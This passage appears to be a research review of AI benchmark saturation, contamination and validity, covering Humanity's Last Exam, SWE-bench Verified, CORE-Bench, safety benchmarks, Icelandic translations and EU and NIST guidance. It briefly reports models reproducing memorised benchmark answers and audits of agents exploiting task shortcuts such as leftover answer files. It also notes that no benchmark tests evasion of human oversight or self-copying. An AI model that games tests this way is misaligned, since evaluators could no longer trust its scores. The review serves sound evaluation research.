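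The evidence on age is stronger than the raw trend suggests, because age had one of the two most consistent effects in a statistical model that accounted for all the recorded properties. Akhtar and colleagues think developers gradually adapt their models to any fixed test, even without training on its questions, but they acknowledge that their data can't establish the cause. Models also become more capable every year, which would saturate old tests anyway.

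Their slides state that private test sets have no protective effect, but four benchmarks are too few to show this. If exactly two of the four were saturated, the 95% range for the share of all private benchmarks that are saturated would run from 15% to 85%. Their advice not to rely on secrecy alone is sensible, since hidden questions still get easier as models improve. The result on expert authors may also arise because experts write harder questions, which take longer to solve.

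A more basic limitation is that the index uses the highest score so far in place of the maximum possible score, so it doesn't show whether scores are near the ceiling. LiveBench, at 79% accuracy, has an index of 0.99, which is higher than the index for MATH-500, at 99% accuracy. Users of the index also need to look at the scores to tell whether a benchmark is saturated or progress on it has stalled.

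### Solved, spoiled, faulty or still open

The benchmarks in the earlier sections reached very different ends.

| Benchmark | Leading result | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 96.8% in 2024 | Largely solved, though its answer key has errors |
| GAIA | 93.4% in June 2026 | Near its ceiling, with the public answers widely copied |
| τ-bench, airline tasks | 70% on the original tasks | Faulty: 24 of the 50 tasks had errors |
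| ImageNet-C | Error score of 19.6 in 2025 | Partly overtaken by web-scale training data |
| SimpleQA Verified | F-score of 55.6 without search in 2025 | Near-perfect scores with search, open without it |
| LAION-C | 67.5% in 2025 | Still open |
| RobustBench | 73.7% since 2024 | Still open, but with few new entries |
| AA-Omniscience | Net score of 54 in November 2026 | Still open, after the removal of easy questions |

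The evidence that models really succeeded is strongest for GSM8K, while errors in the answer key caused much of the apparent limit on τ-bench's airline tasks. Researchers could not have told these cases apart from a leaderboard alone. They had to write new questions for GSM8K and check the existing answers for τ-bench.

τ-bench's successors haven't lasted long either. Artificial Analysis now lists both τ²-Bench Telecom and τ³-Banking among its "legacy" evaluations, along with 12 other tests.

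### From 8% to 74% on Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) shows how fast models can overtake a hard test. The team built it to be the last closed-ended academic test anyone would need, because leading models were scoring above 90% on MMLU, an older set of academic questions. They collected 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts, keeping only questions that leading models had failed.

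In January 2025 the best score on the full set was 8%, by OpenAI's o1. A web article also titled *Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) listed Gemini 3 Pro in the lead with 38.3%. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 74.2% with tools. This rise took 22 months, whereas scores on GSM8K took about three years to rise from 34% to 97%.

The first and latest scores in that rise aren't quite comparable. The first were low by design, because the exam used questions that models of the time had failed, and the latest includes the use of tools such as web search. But tools explain only a small part of the increase. A copy of Anthropic's test results, again titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, lists scores of 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. To stop the model from looking up answers, Anthropic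 blocked websites known to discuss the exam and marked an answer wrong if the model had found it on such a site.

The exam is not saturated. IT之家's *全球最强 AI 模型*, a Chinese news report on the November release, lists GPT-6 Astra at 57.2%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, which is a very clear difference on 2,500 questions. A few weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis had nevertheless replaced the exam in its index with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on the new set straight away, so the new set may not last much longer than the old one.

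### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from open-source projects. A model receives the project's code and a description of a real problem, and has to change the code to fix it. Tests that the model can't see then check the result. OpenAI released it in 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an earlier version, with three engineers on each task.

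The best score then rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out why. At least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and OpenAI judged 82 of them (59.4%) to be seriously flawed.

In 49 tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests called a new function by the name `get_annotation`, which the task never mentioned, so a correct fix with any other name failed. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for things the task didn't describe. In one case, the original programmer had fixed three problems at once, but the task described only the last.

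If no model could pass the 82 flawed tasks fairly, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. That is less than three percentage points above the best score at the time, so almost all the apparent room for improvement was in tasks with bad tests.

Some models did pass such tasks, which led to OpenAI's second reason. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One task's tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the official fix or exact wording from some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash could do this when given only a task's identification number.

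These examples prove contamination, but OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks it affected or how many points it added to any model's score. The company also competes on these rankings, so it has an interest in which test the industry uses. Still, the faulty tests, which other people can check, are reason enough to stop comparing leading models on the full set. Three expert reviews per task had failed to catch these faults, which shows how hard it is to write good tests.

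### What replacement and renewal cost

OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-bench Pro instead. It found some contamination there too, but less, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. In the longer term, OpenAI favours having experts write tasks in private and trained reviewers grade the solutions, though it admits that this takes a lot of resources.

Replacing a benchmark costs money, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that each new test also has to win users and become a standard before its scores mean much. The survey also notes that nobody has yet measured whether benchmarks are becoming useless faster than they used to, despite the common impression that they are.

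Dropping a test also makes comparison harder for people who still rely on it. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no results on MMLU or MATH-500, the tests on which Indian models score best. A buyer in India can't compare a local model with a leading one on these tests, even though they could still show a large difference. The paper adds that a missing score doesn't prove saturation. A developer may leave out a test to save money or to hide a weak result.

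One alternative is to keep old tests but give them less weight. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes a combined score in which a benchmark's weight falls towards zero as the leading models' scores on it converge, so nobody has to decide when to retire a test. However, a model's combined score can change when other models improve, which makes scores harder to compare over time. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) rates the benchmarks themselves, partly on how well they separate models. Benchmarks already known to be saturated averaged 0.23 on its scale, and active ones averaged 0.61. This gap is less impressive than it looks because the rating also counts adoption, and benchmarks were classed as active partly because developers still reported them.

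Another option is to renew a benchmark's questions, as Artificial Analysis (2026) did with AA-Omniscience. The company also removed that test's public questions and replaced the physics test CritPt with a private set of 40 hard questions. After these changes, 60% of its index depended on hidden questions or answers.

This makes the index harder to train on, but outsiders can no longer check most of the answer keys, and faults like those in SWE-bench Verified could go unnoticed for longer. Small, hard tests are also imprecise. At 50% accuracy, a 40-question test has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. Scores from before and after a renewal aren't comparable, so Artificial Analysis had to introduce a second index to track progress over time.

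Akhtar and colleagues recommend making benchmarks larger and renewing them regularly. Their data give a reason to doubt that renewal prevents saturation, since LiveBench and LiveCodeBench both receive new questions and had high or very high saturation indices. New questions of the same difficulty prevent memorisation, but they don't separate models that are equally good at that kind of question.

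### What CORE-Bench showed after its scores levelled off

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, object to routinely replacing every saturated test with a harder one. They argue that accuracy is only one thing a test can measure, and they try to show this with CORE-Bench Hard. In each of its 45 tasks, an agent has to reproduce the results of a scientific paper from the paper's code, its data and a short description. The agent must install the right software, run the code and answer questions about the output.

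When agents came close to a perfect score, Nadgir and colleagues used a language model to search the records of the agents' runs for suspicious behaviour, and checked many of the records by hand. They found errors in 15 tasks, such as wrong official answers. Another 20 tasks had shortcuts, such as a file left over from an earlier run that contained the answer. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to run into these faults, so the stronger agents' success made the test easier to repair. The researchers corrected or removed the affected tasks and added ten new ones, for a total of 39.

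The repaired test was still saturated. One agent solved all 39 tasks and several others solved 38. Twelve agents also scored between 84% and 100% on 19 tasks from mostly different fields, such as physics and engineering. These results are fairly good evidence that the agents had learned to do this kind of work and were not just exploiting faults, although 19 tasks are too few to detect a moderate drop.

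Agents with the same accuracy differed in cost and in which tasks they solved. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at a high reasoning setting both solved 38 of the 39 tasks, but the first cost about 60% less to run. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 tasks with each of two scaffolds, but the outcomes differed on 12 tasks. The choice of scaffold could matter more than the choice of model. With the researchers' CORE-Agent scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 solved every task and GPT-5.4 solved only 51%. GPT-5.4 reached 95% with OpenAI's scaffold.

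To measure reliability, the team ran five agents five more times each and asked for their confidence after every task. The agents succeeded in 93% of runs but stated an average confidence of only 32%. Their confidence fell as more commands failed during a task, but the number of failed commands was unrelated to whether the final answer was right. No agent's stated confidence distinguished its successes from its failures better than chance. A company using these agents would have to check either all of their work or a random sample.

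These extra measures also have limits when accuracy is close to 100%. The reliability test covered about 975 runs, of which fewer than 70 failed, and many of those failures probably came from the same few tasks. Consistency also has little room to vary, because under the formula that Rabanser and colleagues now use, an agent with 97% accuracy scores at least (2 × 0.97 − 1)², or 0.88, however its failures are spread. Nadgir and colleagues found that more accurate agents were more consistent, which partly follows from the arithmetic. High accuracy doesn't restrict cost or stated confidence in this way, so they are better for comparing agents that almost always succeed.

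The last part of the study tested whether the agents were useful to people. Five of the researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 papers in 50 sessions of up to three hours, half of them with an agent. The sessions without an agent took about 2.1 times as long. Five of them hit the time limit, and none of the sessions with an agent did, so the real difference is probably larger. In 19 of the 25 sessions with an agent, the agent did all the work. But the study had no independently verified answers for these papers, so it measured speed and not correctness. The participants were also the study's own researchers, and they knew when they had help.

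### Whether saturation is bad news

A saturated leaderboard can reflect real success if the test is valid, which is why Akhtar and colleagues call saturation neutral. CORE-Bench is a good example, since its scores stayed high after both the repairs and the change of field. Some tests are also meant to set a minimum standard rather than rank models. If every chatbot earned an Excellent on AILuminate without refusing harmless requests, that would be a success for safety, and no harder test would be needed to prove it.

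The last few points of accuracy can matter more than all the earlier ones. Suppose a company handles 100,000 requests a day. A system with 99% accuracy makes 1,000 mistakes a day, and one with 99.9% accuracy makes 100. Yet they are less than one point apart on a leaderboard. On a test of 39 independent tasks, both would get a perfect score about 65% of the time, so the company often couldn't use the test to tell which system is better.

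The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different uses. A saturated benchmark can show that models have mastered its tasks well enough to be used under a person's supervision, as in the CORE-Bench sessions. Showing that they are safe to use unsupervised takes far more items or a search for the rare inputs that cause failures. Developers have little reason to fund either, since they can rank models with a new, harder test but not with a saturated one.

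Saturation does the most harm when the test is also faulty. Of the 60 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied, 40 had documented problems such as wrong answers or contamination. Akhtar and Reuel warn that high scores on such tests create false confidence that a question about a model's abilities is settled. They especially worry about regulations that name specific benchmarks, because officials often can't update a list as fast as its tests become outdated. If a regulator had required a minimum score on SWE-bench Verified in 2025, by early 2026 the rule would have rewarded models partly for memorizing the answers.

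## What the benchmarks leave out

Developers can replace a saturated benchmark with a harder one, but the new test may leave out the same conditions. The seven benchmark families share several gaps even though their tasks are very different. In the table, "none" marks something a benchmark could test or score but doesn't.

| Benchmarks | Change between tests | Task | Language | Length of one test | Severity of failure |
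|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, LAION-C | Digital damage to photographs | Naming objects | No text | One image | None |
| RobustBench | Tiny pixel changes chosen to cause errors | Naming objects | No text | One image | None |
| ImageNetV2, WILDS | New photographs, places and people | Naming objects, finding tumours, spotting toxic comments and others | Mostly English, where there is text | One item | None |
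| GSM8K and its variants | New problems, new numbers, added sentences | School maths | English, with 250 problems also translated | One question | None |
| SimpleQA, AA-Omniscience | None | Recalling facts | English | One question | An error can cost more than no answer |
| τ-bench, GAIA | Repeated runs; the Princeton study added rewording, new data formats and tool faults | Customer service, web research | English | One task | None, except in the Princeton study |
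| AILuminate | None in the main test, fixed attacks in a draft | Declining improper requests | English and French | One reply | A grade per hazard, but every violation counts the same |

Benchmarks most often leave out how serious an error is. ImageNet-C penalizes a model as much for confusing two breeds of terrier as for mistaking gyromitra, a poisonous mushroom, for the edible hen-of-the-woods.

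No benchmark follows a system beyond a single task or conversation. An agent may attempt a τ-bench task eight times, but each attempt starts afresh, so the results can't show whether the agent gets worse over a month of use, after a model update, or as customers learn to exploit it.

The benchmarks also leave out some combinations of conditions that they cover separately. RobustBench tests image models against deliberate attacks, and AILuminate's draft test does the same for chatbots, but neither of the agent benchmarks, τ-bench and GAIA, includes such attacks.

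The cost of a gap is easy to calculate. If a benchmark covers a share *q* of the situations a system will meet, and the system succeeds in a share *s* of those, its overall success rate lies between

*q* · *s* and *q* · *s* + (1 − *q*).

If a benchmark covers 80% of the cases that arise in use and a system scores 90% on it, the system's overall success rate could be anywhere from 72% to 92%. Adding more items of the same kinds would make the 90% more precise, but the range would stay 20 points wide because the other 20% of cases would still be untested.

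### Too little of a property, or a different one

These gaps come from testing too little of a property. A shop that tests its refund system only in English, for example, can fix the gap by adding requests in Spanish. A benchmark can also test a different property from the one in its name. If the shop's test marks a reply wrong whenever it breaks a strict data format, the score partly measures formatting, and adding more requests won't change that.

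Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, looked for both faults in published benchmarks for language models. They searched 46,114 articles from six leading conferences and found 2,189 that mentioned both benchmarks and language models. They used a language model to narrow these to 522, and 29 experts then picked out 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. The experts answered 21 questions about each article.

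| What the article does | Share of the 445 articles |
|---|---|
| Defines the property it measures | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence that the benchmark measures that property | 53.4% |
| Uses at least some artificial tasks | 40.7% |
| Compares the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uses statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

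Almost half of the articles' definitions concerned properties whose meaning is disputed, such as harmlessness, so only about 41% of the articles offered a widely accepted definition.

Many benchmarks tested too little because their makers used whatever questions were at hand. Bean and colleagues give the example of a maths exam that forbids calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on it is weak evidence of how the model handles larger ones. The results of their review imply that about 39% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on such convenient sources, although its recommendations put the figure at 27%.

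Some benchmarks also test skills they aren't meant to measure. Bean and colleagues note that 21% of the benchmarks they reviewed require a particular output format, which can itself be difficult for a model. OpenAI presented GSM8K as a test of reasoning, but it also requires arithmetic. To separate the two, the reviewers suggest letting models answer with an expression such as 3 × 2 × 2 × 52, which the grader would then calculate. They conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of school maths, but that problems arise when people treat it as a test of logical reasoning.

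The review covers only conference papers up to 2024, so it misses benchmarks that companies released without peer review, such as SimpleQA. Most articles had one main reviewer. When two people reviewed the same 46 articles, their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The reviewers recorded what benchmark makers wrote and did, which is only indirect evidence of whether a test works. An article that doesn't discuss validity may still describe a good test. Researchers need the scores of many models to find out whether a benchmark measures something distinct.

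### Safety scores that rise with capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, collected such scores to find out which safety benchmarks mostly measure general capability. They took the results of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, including GSM8K, and put them all on a common scale. They then computed the weighted sum of results along which the models differed most:

capability score = *w*₁ · (result on test 1) + … + *w*₁₂ · (result on test 12).

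This single number captured about 71% of the variation in the models' results. The researchers reversed scales where necessary so that higher always meant safer, then calculated the number's rank correlation with each safety benchmark. For image models, they used ImageNet accuracy as the capability score.

| Test | Intended property | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Recognising unusually hard natural photographs | 0.98 |
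| Brier score, academic questions | Well-judged confidence | 0.96 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| AdvGLUE | Understanding text altered to mislead a model | 0.66 |
| Calibration error, academic questions | Well-judged confidence | 0.20 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | Resisting attempts to get harmful replies | −0.31 |
| Pixel changes computed for each image | Resisting deliberate attack | −0.42 |

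For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other. Ren and colleagues conclude that about half of the safety benchmarks mostly track capability. A developer could therefore train a larger model and present its better results on these tests as progress on safety, which is what the paper's title refers to.

Robustness tests vary in how much they measure something other than capability. AdvGLUE alters the text of an older language test called GLUE, and scores on the original questions had a correlation of 0.62 with capability. The alterations made the test harder but no more distinct from capability. Tests using attacks computed for a particular image model did measure something else, which supports RobustBench's approach despite its narrow threat model.

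The two rows on confidence differ because of how the Brier score is built. It is the sum of two parts:

Brier score = average of (accuracy − confidence)² + average of accuracy · (1 − accuracy),

where accuracy means the share of right answers among those given with the same confidence. For two perfectly calibrated models, one always 60% confident and the other always 90%, the first part is zero. The second part is 0.24 for the first model and 0.09 for the second, purely because the second is more accurate. Ren and colleagues therefore consider the Brier score highly misleading for comparing the calibration of different models, and recommend calibration error instead.

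A hospital that wants fewer false answers has no reason to care whether they became rarer through safety work or through general progress. Even so, the benchmark is redundant if ranking the models by accuracy would put them in the same order.

How often that happens is less certain than the correlations suggest. The models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to some of the largest open models of the time. The largest models will outscore the smallest on almost any test, but buyers usually compare models of similar ability, among which the correlation may be much weaker. The sample was also small, at 26 models. Ren and colleagues call a correlation low if it is below 0.40, but with a sample of that size, a measured correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.7. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

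### Safety tests that share a name

A larger study by Desai, Truong and colleagues, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, followed in September 2026. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and grouped the benchmarks by the property each is meant to measure. If the benchmarks do measure those properties, two tests of bias should rank models in a similar order, while a test of bias and a test of reasoning should rank them less similarly.

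Scores on capability benchmarks with the same name were correlated, but scores on those with different names were often correlated just as strongly, so "knowledge" and "reasoning" tests were hard to tell apart. Among safety benchmarks, even the correlations between two tests of refusal, or two tests of bias, were often weak and sometimes negative. A company that reports a good result on one bias test has therefore given little evidence of how it would do on another.

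Desai and colleagues fitted a regression to predict how well any two of the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks would agree. Sharing a scoring format had twice the weight of sharing a subject (0.275 against 0.138). When they grouped the scoring formats into just two kinds, graded by a language model or not, sharing a subject no longer helped predict agreement.

They also found that BBQ, a popular test of social bias, probably measures the wrong property. One of its questions describes a man and a woman who go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may pick the man, but so may a model that reasons carelessly. BBQ's accuracy score agreed more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Developers often publish BBQ as the only bias result for a new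 model.

AILuminate's grades don't measure usefulness, which matters because models that did better at refusing harmful requests tended to do worse on tests of excessive refusal.

Weak agreement doesn't prove that a test is bad. Desai and colleagues point out that bias may be several properties under one name, in which case good tests of different properties needn't agree. They didn't remove the effect of general ability, which may explain much of the agreement between capability tests. The main patterns held separately for models released before and after October 2024, so they aren't limited to older models.

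### Flawed translations in Icelandic tests

Desai and colleagues left out benchmarks that didn't use English or Latin characters. This exclusion is common, and it is one reason so little is known about reliability in other languages. The cheapest way to fill that gap is to translate an English test by machine, but the translated test can itself be faulty.

In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues checked 12 tests used to rank language models in Icelandic. Three of the researchers, all trained in Icelandic linguistics, read random samples of 20 to 250 items from each test and marked each item as valid, flawed or severely flawed.

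In a machine translation of HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, none of the 250 sampled items were valid. In a translated version of MMLU, an academic test, fewer than 10% of the sampled items were valid, though the sample had only 28. Two leaderboards used different machine translations of the same American school science test, and about 20% of the sampled items were valid in one and 55% in the other. By contrast, the sample from WinoGrande, which people had translated and adapted, contained no severely flawed items.

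Some of the errors were ones no Icelander would make. A program that replaced foreign names with local ones turned Louis Pasteur into Louis Guðmundsson in a question about pasteurisation. Another item consisted of the Icelandic word for "gases" repeated 399 times. Tests described as human-translated can also contain such errors. In a reading test whose makers say that people translated it without machine help, the correct answer to one question was the country Turkey, which was translated as the bird.

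A model may fail such a question despite understanding Icelandic well, or pass it by guessing the English original. Ingimundarson and colleagues didn't measure how much these errors change the ranking of models. Their "severely flawed" label covers both wrong answers, which certainly affect scores, and clumsy translations that a model might still understand. The reviewers also knew which tests were machine-translated, and they agreed poorly on some of them. Still, the errors are blatant enough to justify having a native speaker check any translated test.

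### Whether scores predict failures in use

A sound benchmark with good coverage should predict how often a system fails in use. Researchers could check this directly by comparing the scores of several deployed systems with counts of their failures. The main results for the seven benchmark families instead compare scores with other scores, or with people's performance on the same items. WILDS comes closest, because its tumour images come from real hospitals, but nobody was using the models to treat patients.

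In its comment on NIST's draft guidance, Princeton University refers to a growing body of field reports that AI agents do worse in deployment than on benchmarks, but it doesn't name any of the reports. In Bean and colleagues' review, 31% of articles made a comparison with a more realistic setting. These articles provide weaker evidence than field reports because that setting may be another test.

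A system's test score can differ from its performance in use even when every test item is sound. Suppose an agent completes 95% of simple requests and 50% of complicated ones. On a test where 80% of requests are simple, it scores 86%. If only 40% of real customers' requests are simple, it succeeds 68% of the time. A company that keeps records of its requests can correct for this by reweighting the results, but only for the kinds of request that the test included.

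Studies of deployed systems will also be hard to interpret, because companies mostly deploy systems that did well in tests. Among systems that all scored above 90%, scores may have almost no relation to failures in use, even if the test was very good at screening out worse systems.

Researchers need reports of failures that they can match to test results. Princeton's comment recommends something like the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects structured, anonymous accounts of incidents from pilots and others. If each report on an AI system recorded the cause of the failure, such as inconsistency or a reworded instruction, researchers could check whether the system had done poorly on the corresponding test.

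### The case for narrow tests

Narrow tests are quick to run. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks in about 1,050 hours on Nvidia's H200 chips, or around 20 minutes for each model on each benchmark, although they capped each benchmark at 1,000 items and the closed models presumably ran on their developers' own machines. A field trial of one AI system in a hospital could take months. NIST recommends automated benchmarks particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or money, but notes that these benchmarks can't meet every objective.

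Narrow tests are also repeatable, like AILuminate's fixed prompts, so a developer can catch a fault in an update before it reaches customers. They make the fault easier to locate, too. If accuracy falls only on blurred images, the developer knows where to look, whereas a drop in a broad score could have dozens of causes. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the parts of a complicated skill separately, which means using more narrow tests.

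The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automation favours properties a machine can grade over those the evaluator cares about. The 445 articles fit that concern, since 81% of their benchmarks rely at least partly on an exact match with an official answer. The Network suggests using automated tests as a baseline or for screening, alongside periodic human review. That is a good reason to use narrow tests, but it doesn't justify broad claims based on them.

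### EU requirements and six popular benchmarks

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. It names no benchmark and sets no minimum score. The seven benchmark families provide partial evidence on accuracy, faults and attacks, but none of them tests a system throughout its lifecycle.

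Separate rules apply to the most powerful general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice describes how their developers can comply. Under the Code, evaluations should have external validity, meaning that results under test conditions should carry over to real conditions. The Code also lists capabilities and tendencies that could lead to large-scale harm.

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared that list with 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks, including MMLU, BBQ and Humanity's Last Exam. A language model labelled each question with any of 13 capabilities and nine tendencies that the question tested. On a sample of 597 questions, its labels agreed well with those of human experts.

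On average, 62% of a benchmark's relevant questions were about hallucination and 31% were about unreliable performance. Only five questions were about autonomy. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research.

None of the six benchmarks systematically tested whether a model would give the same answer the next day, or to a slightly altered question. They included more than 36,000 questions on reliability, but most came from MMLU, where "reliability" instead meant differences in accuracy between academic subjects.

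There is less reason to trust the exact percentages. MMLU's test set has about 14,000 questions, but the study's figure of 115,700 matches the whole download, which is mostly training material. The language model also classified 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as testing a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways, which is an odd description of academic questions. The human check included only 30 questions from that exam.

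The zeros are more believable, since exam-style questions could hardly show whether a model would copy itself. But they come from six benchmarks that Prandi and colleagues chose, leaving out coding tests and a biology test that their own survey lists as used by OpenAI and Anthropic. They acknowledge that developers also commission specialised, often confidential tests from outside organisations. The study therefore shows that these popular question sets can't establish compliance by themselves, but not that nobody tests for the missing dangers.

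### NIST's draft guidance and the cost of measuring reliability

NIST's January 2026 draft guidance is voluntary and covers three stages of evaluation: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. It focuses on capability, though NIST notes that many of the practices also suit robustness tests.

The Princeton group argues that reliability should be an objective in its own right, because NIST's own risk framework treats validity and reliability as the foundation of trustworthy AI. The group asks NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement, whereas the draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. It also wants evaluators to reword instructions, record each system's confidence and publish full transcripts. Evaluators should report whether people will check the system's work, because 90% accuracy may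 be enough for a supervised assistant but far too low for an agent acting alone.

Meeting these requests would fill several of the gaps in the table, but it would take many more test runs. The group's evidence came from more than 500 benchmark runs on 14 models, or about 36 per model, whereas a plain accuracy test on the same two benchmarks would have needed two per model. A small organisation may be unable to afford that many, and NIST recommends automated tests partly because they cost little. A sensible compromise would be to require repeated runs only when a system will act without supervision.

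The International Network's July 2026 guidance, which builds on NIST's draft, does not cover tests of agents and refers readers to the Princeton study on reliability.

ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes an August draft from NIST that helps organisations build their own evaluations from separate events instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. An airline could then test a system in the languages its customers speak and check for the mistakes that would be most expensive for it. Its results would be comparable with another airline's only if the two agreed to use some of the same events.
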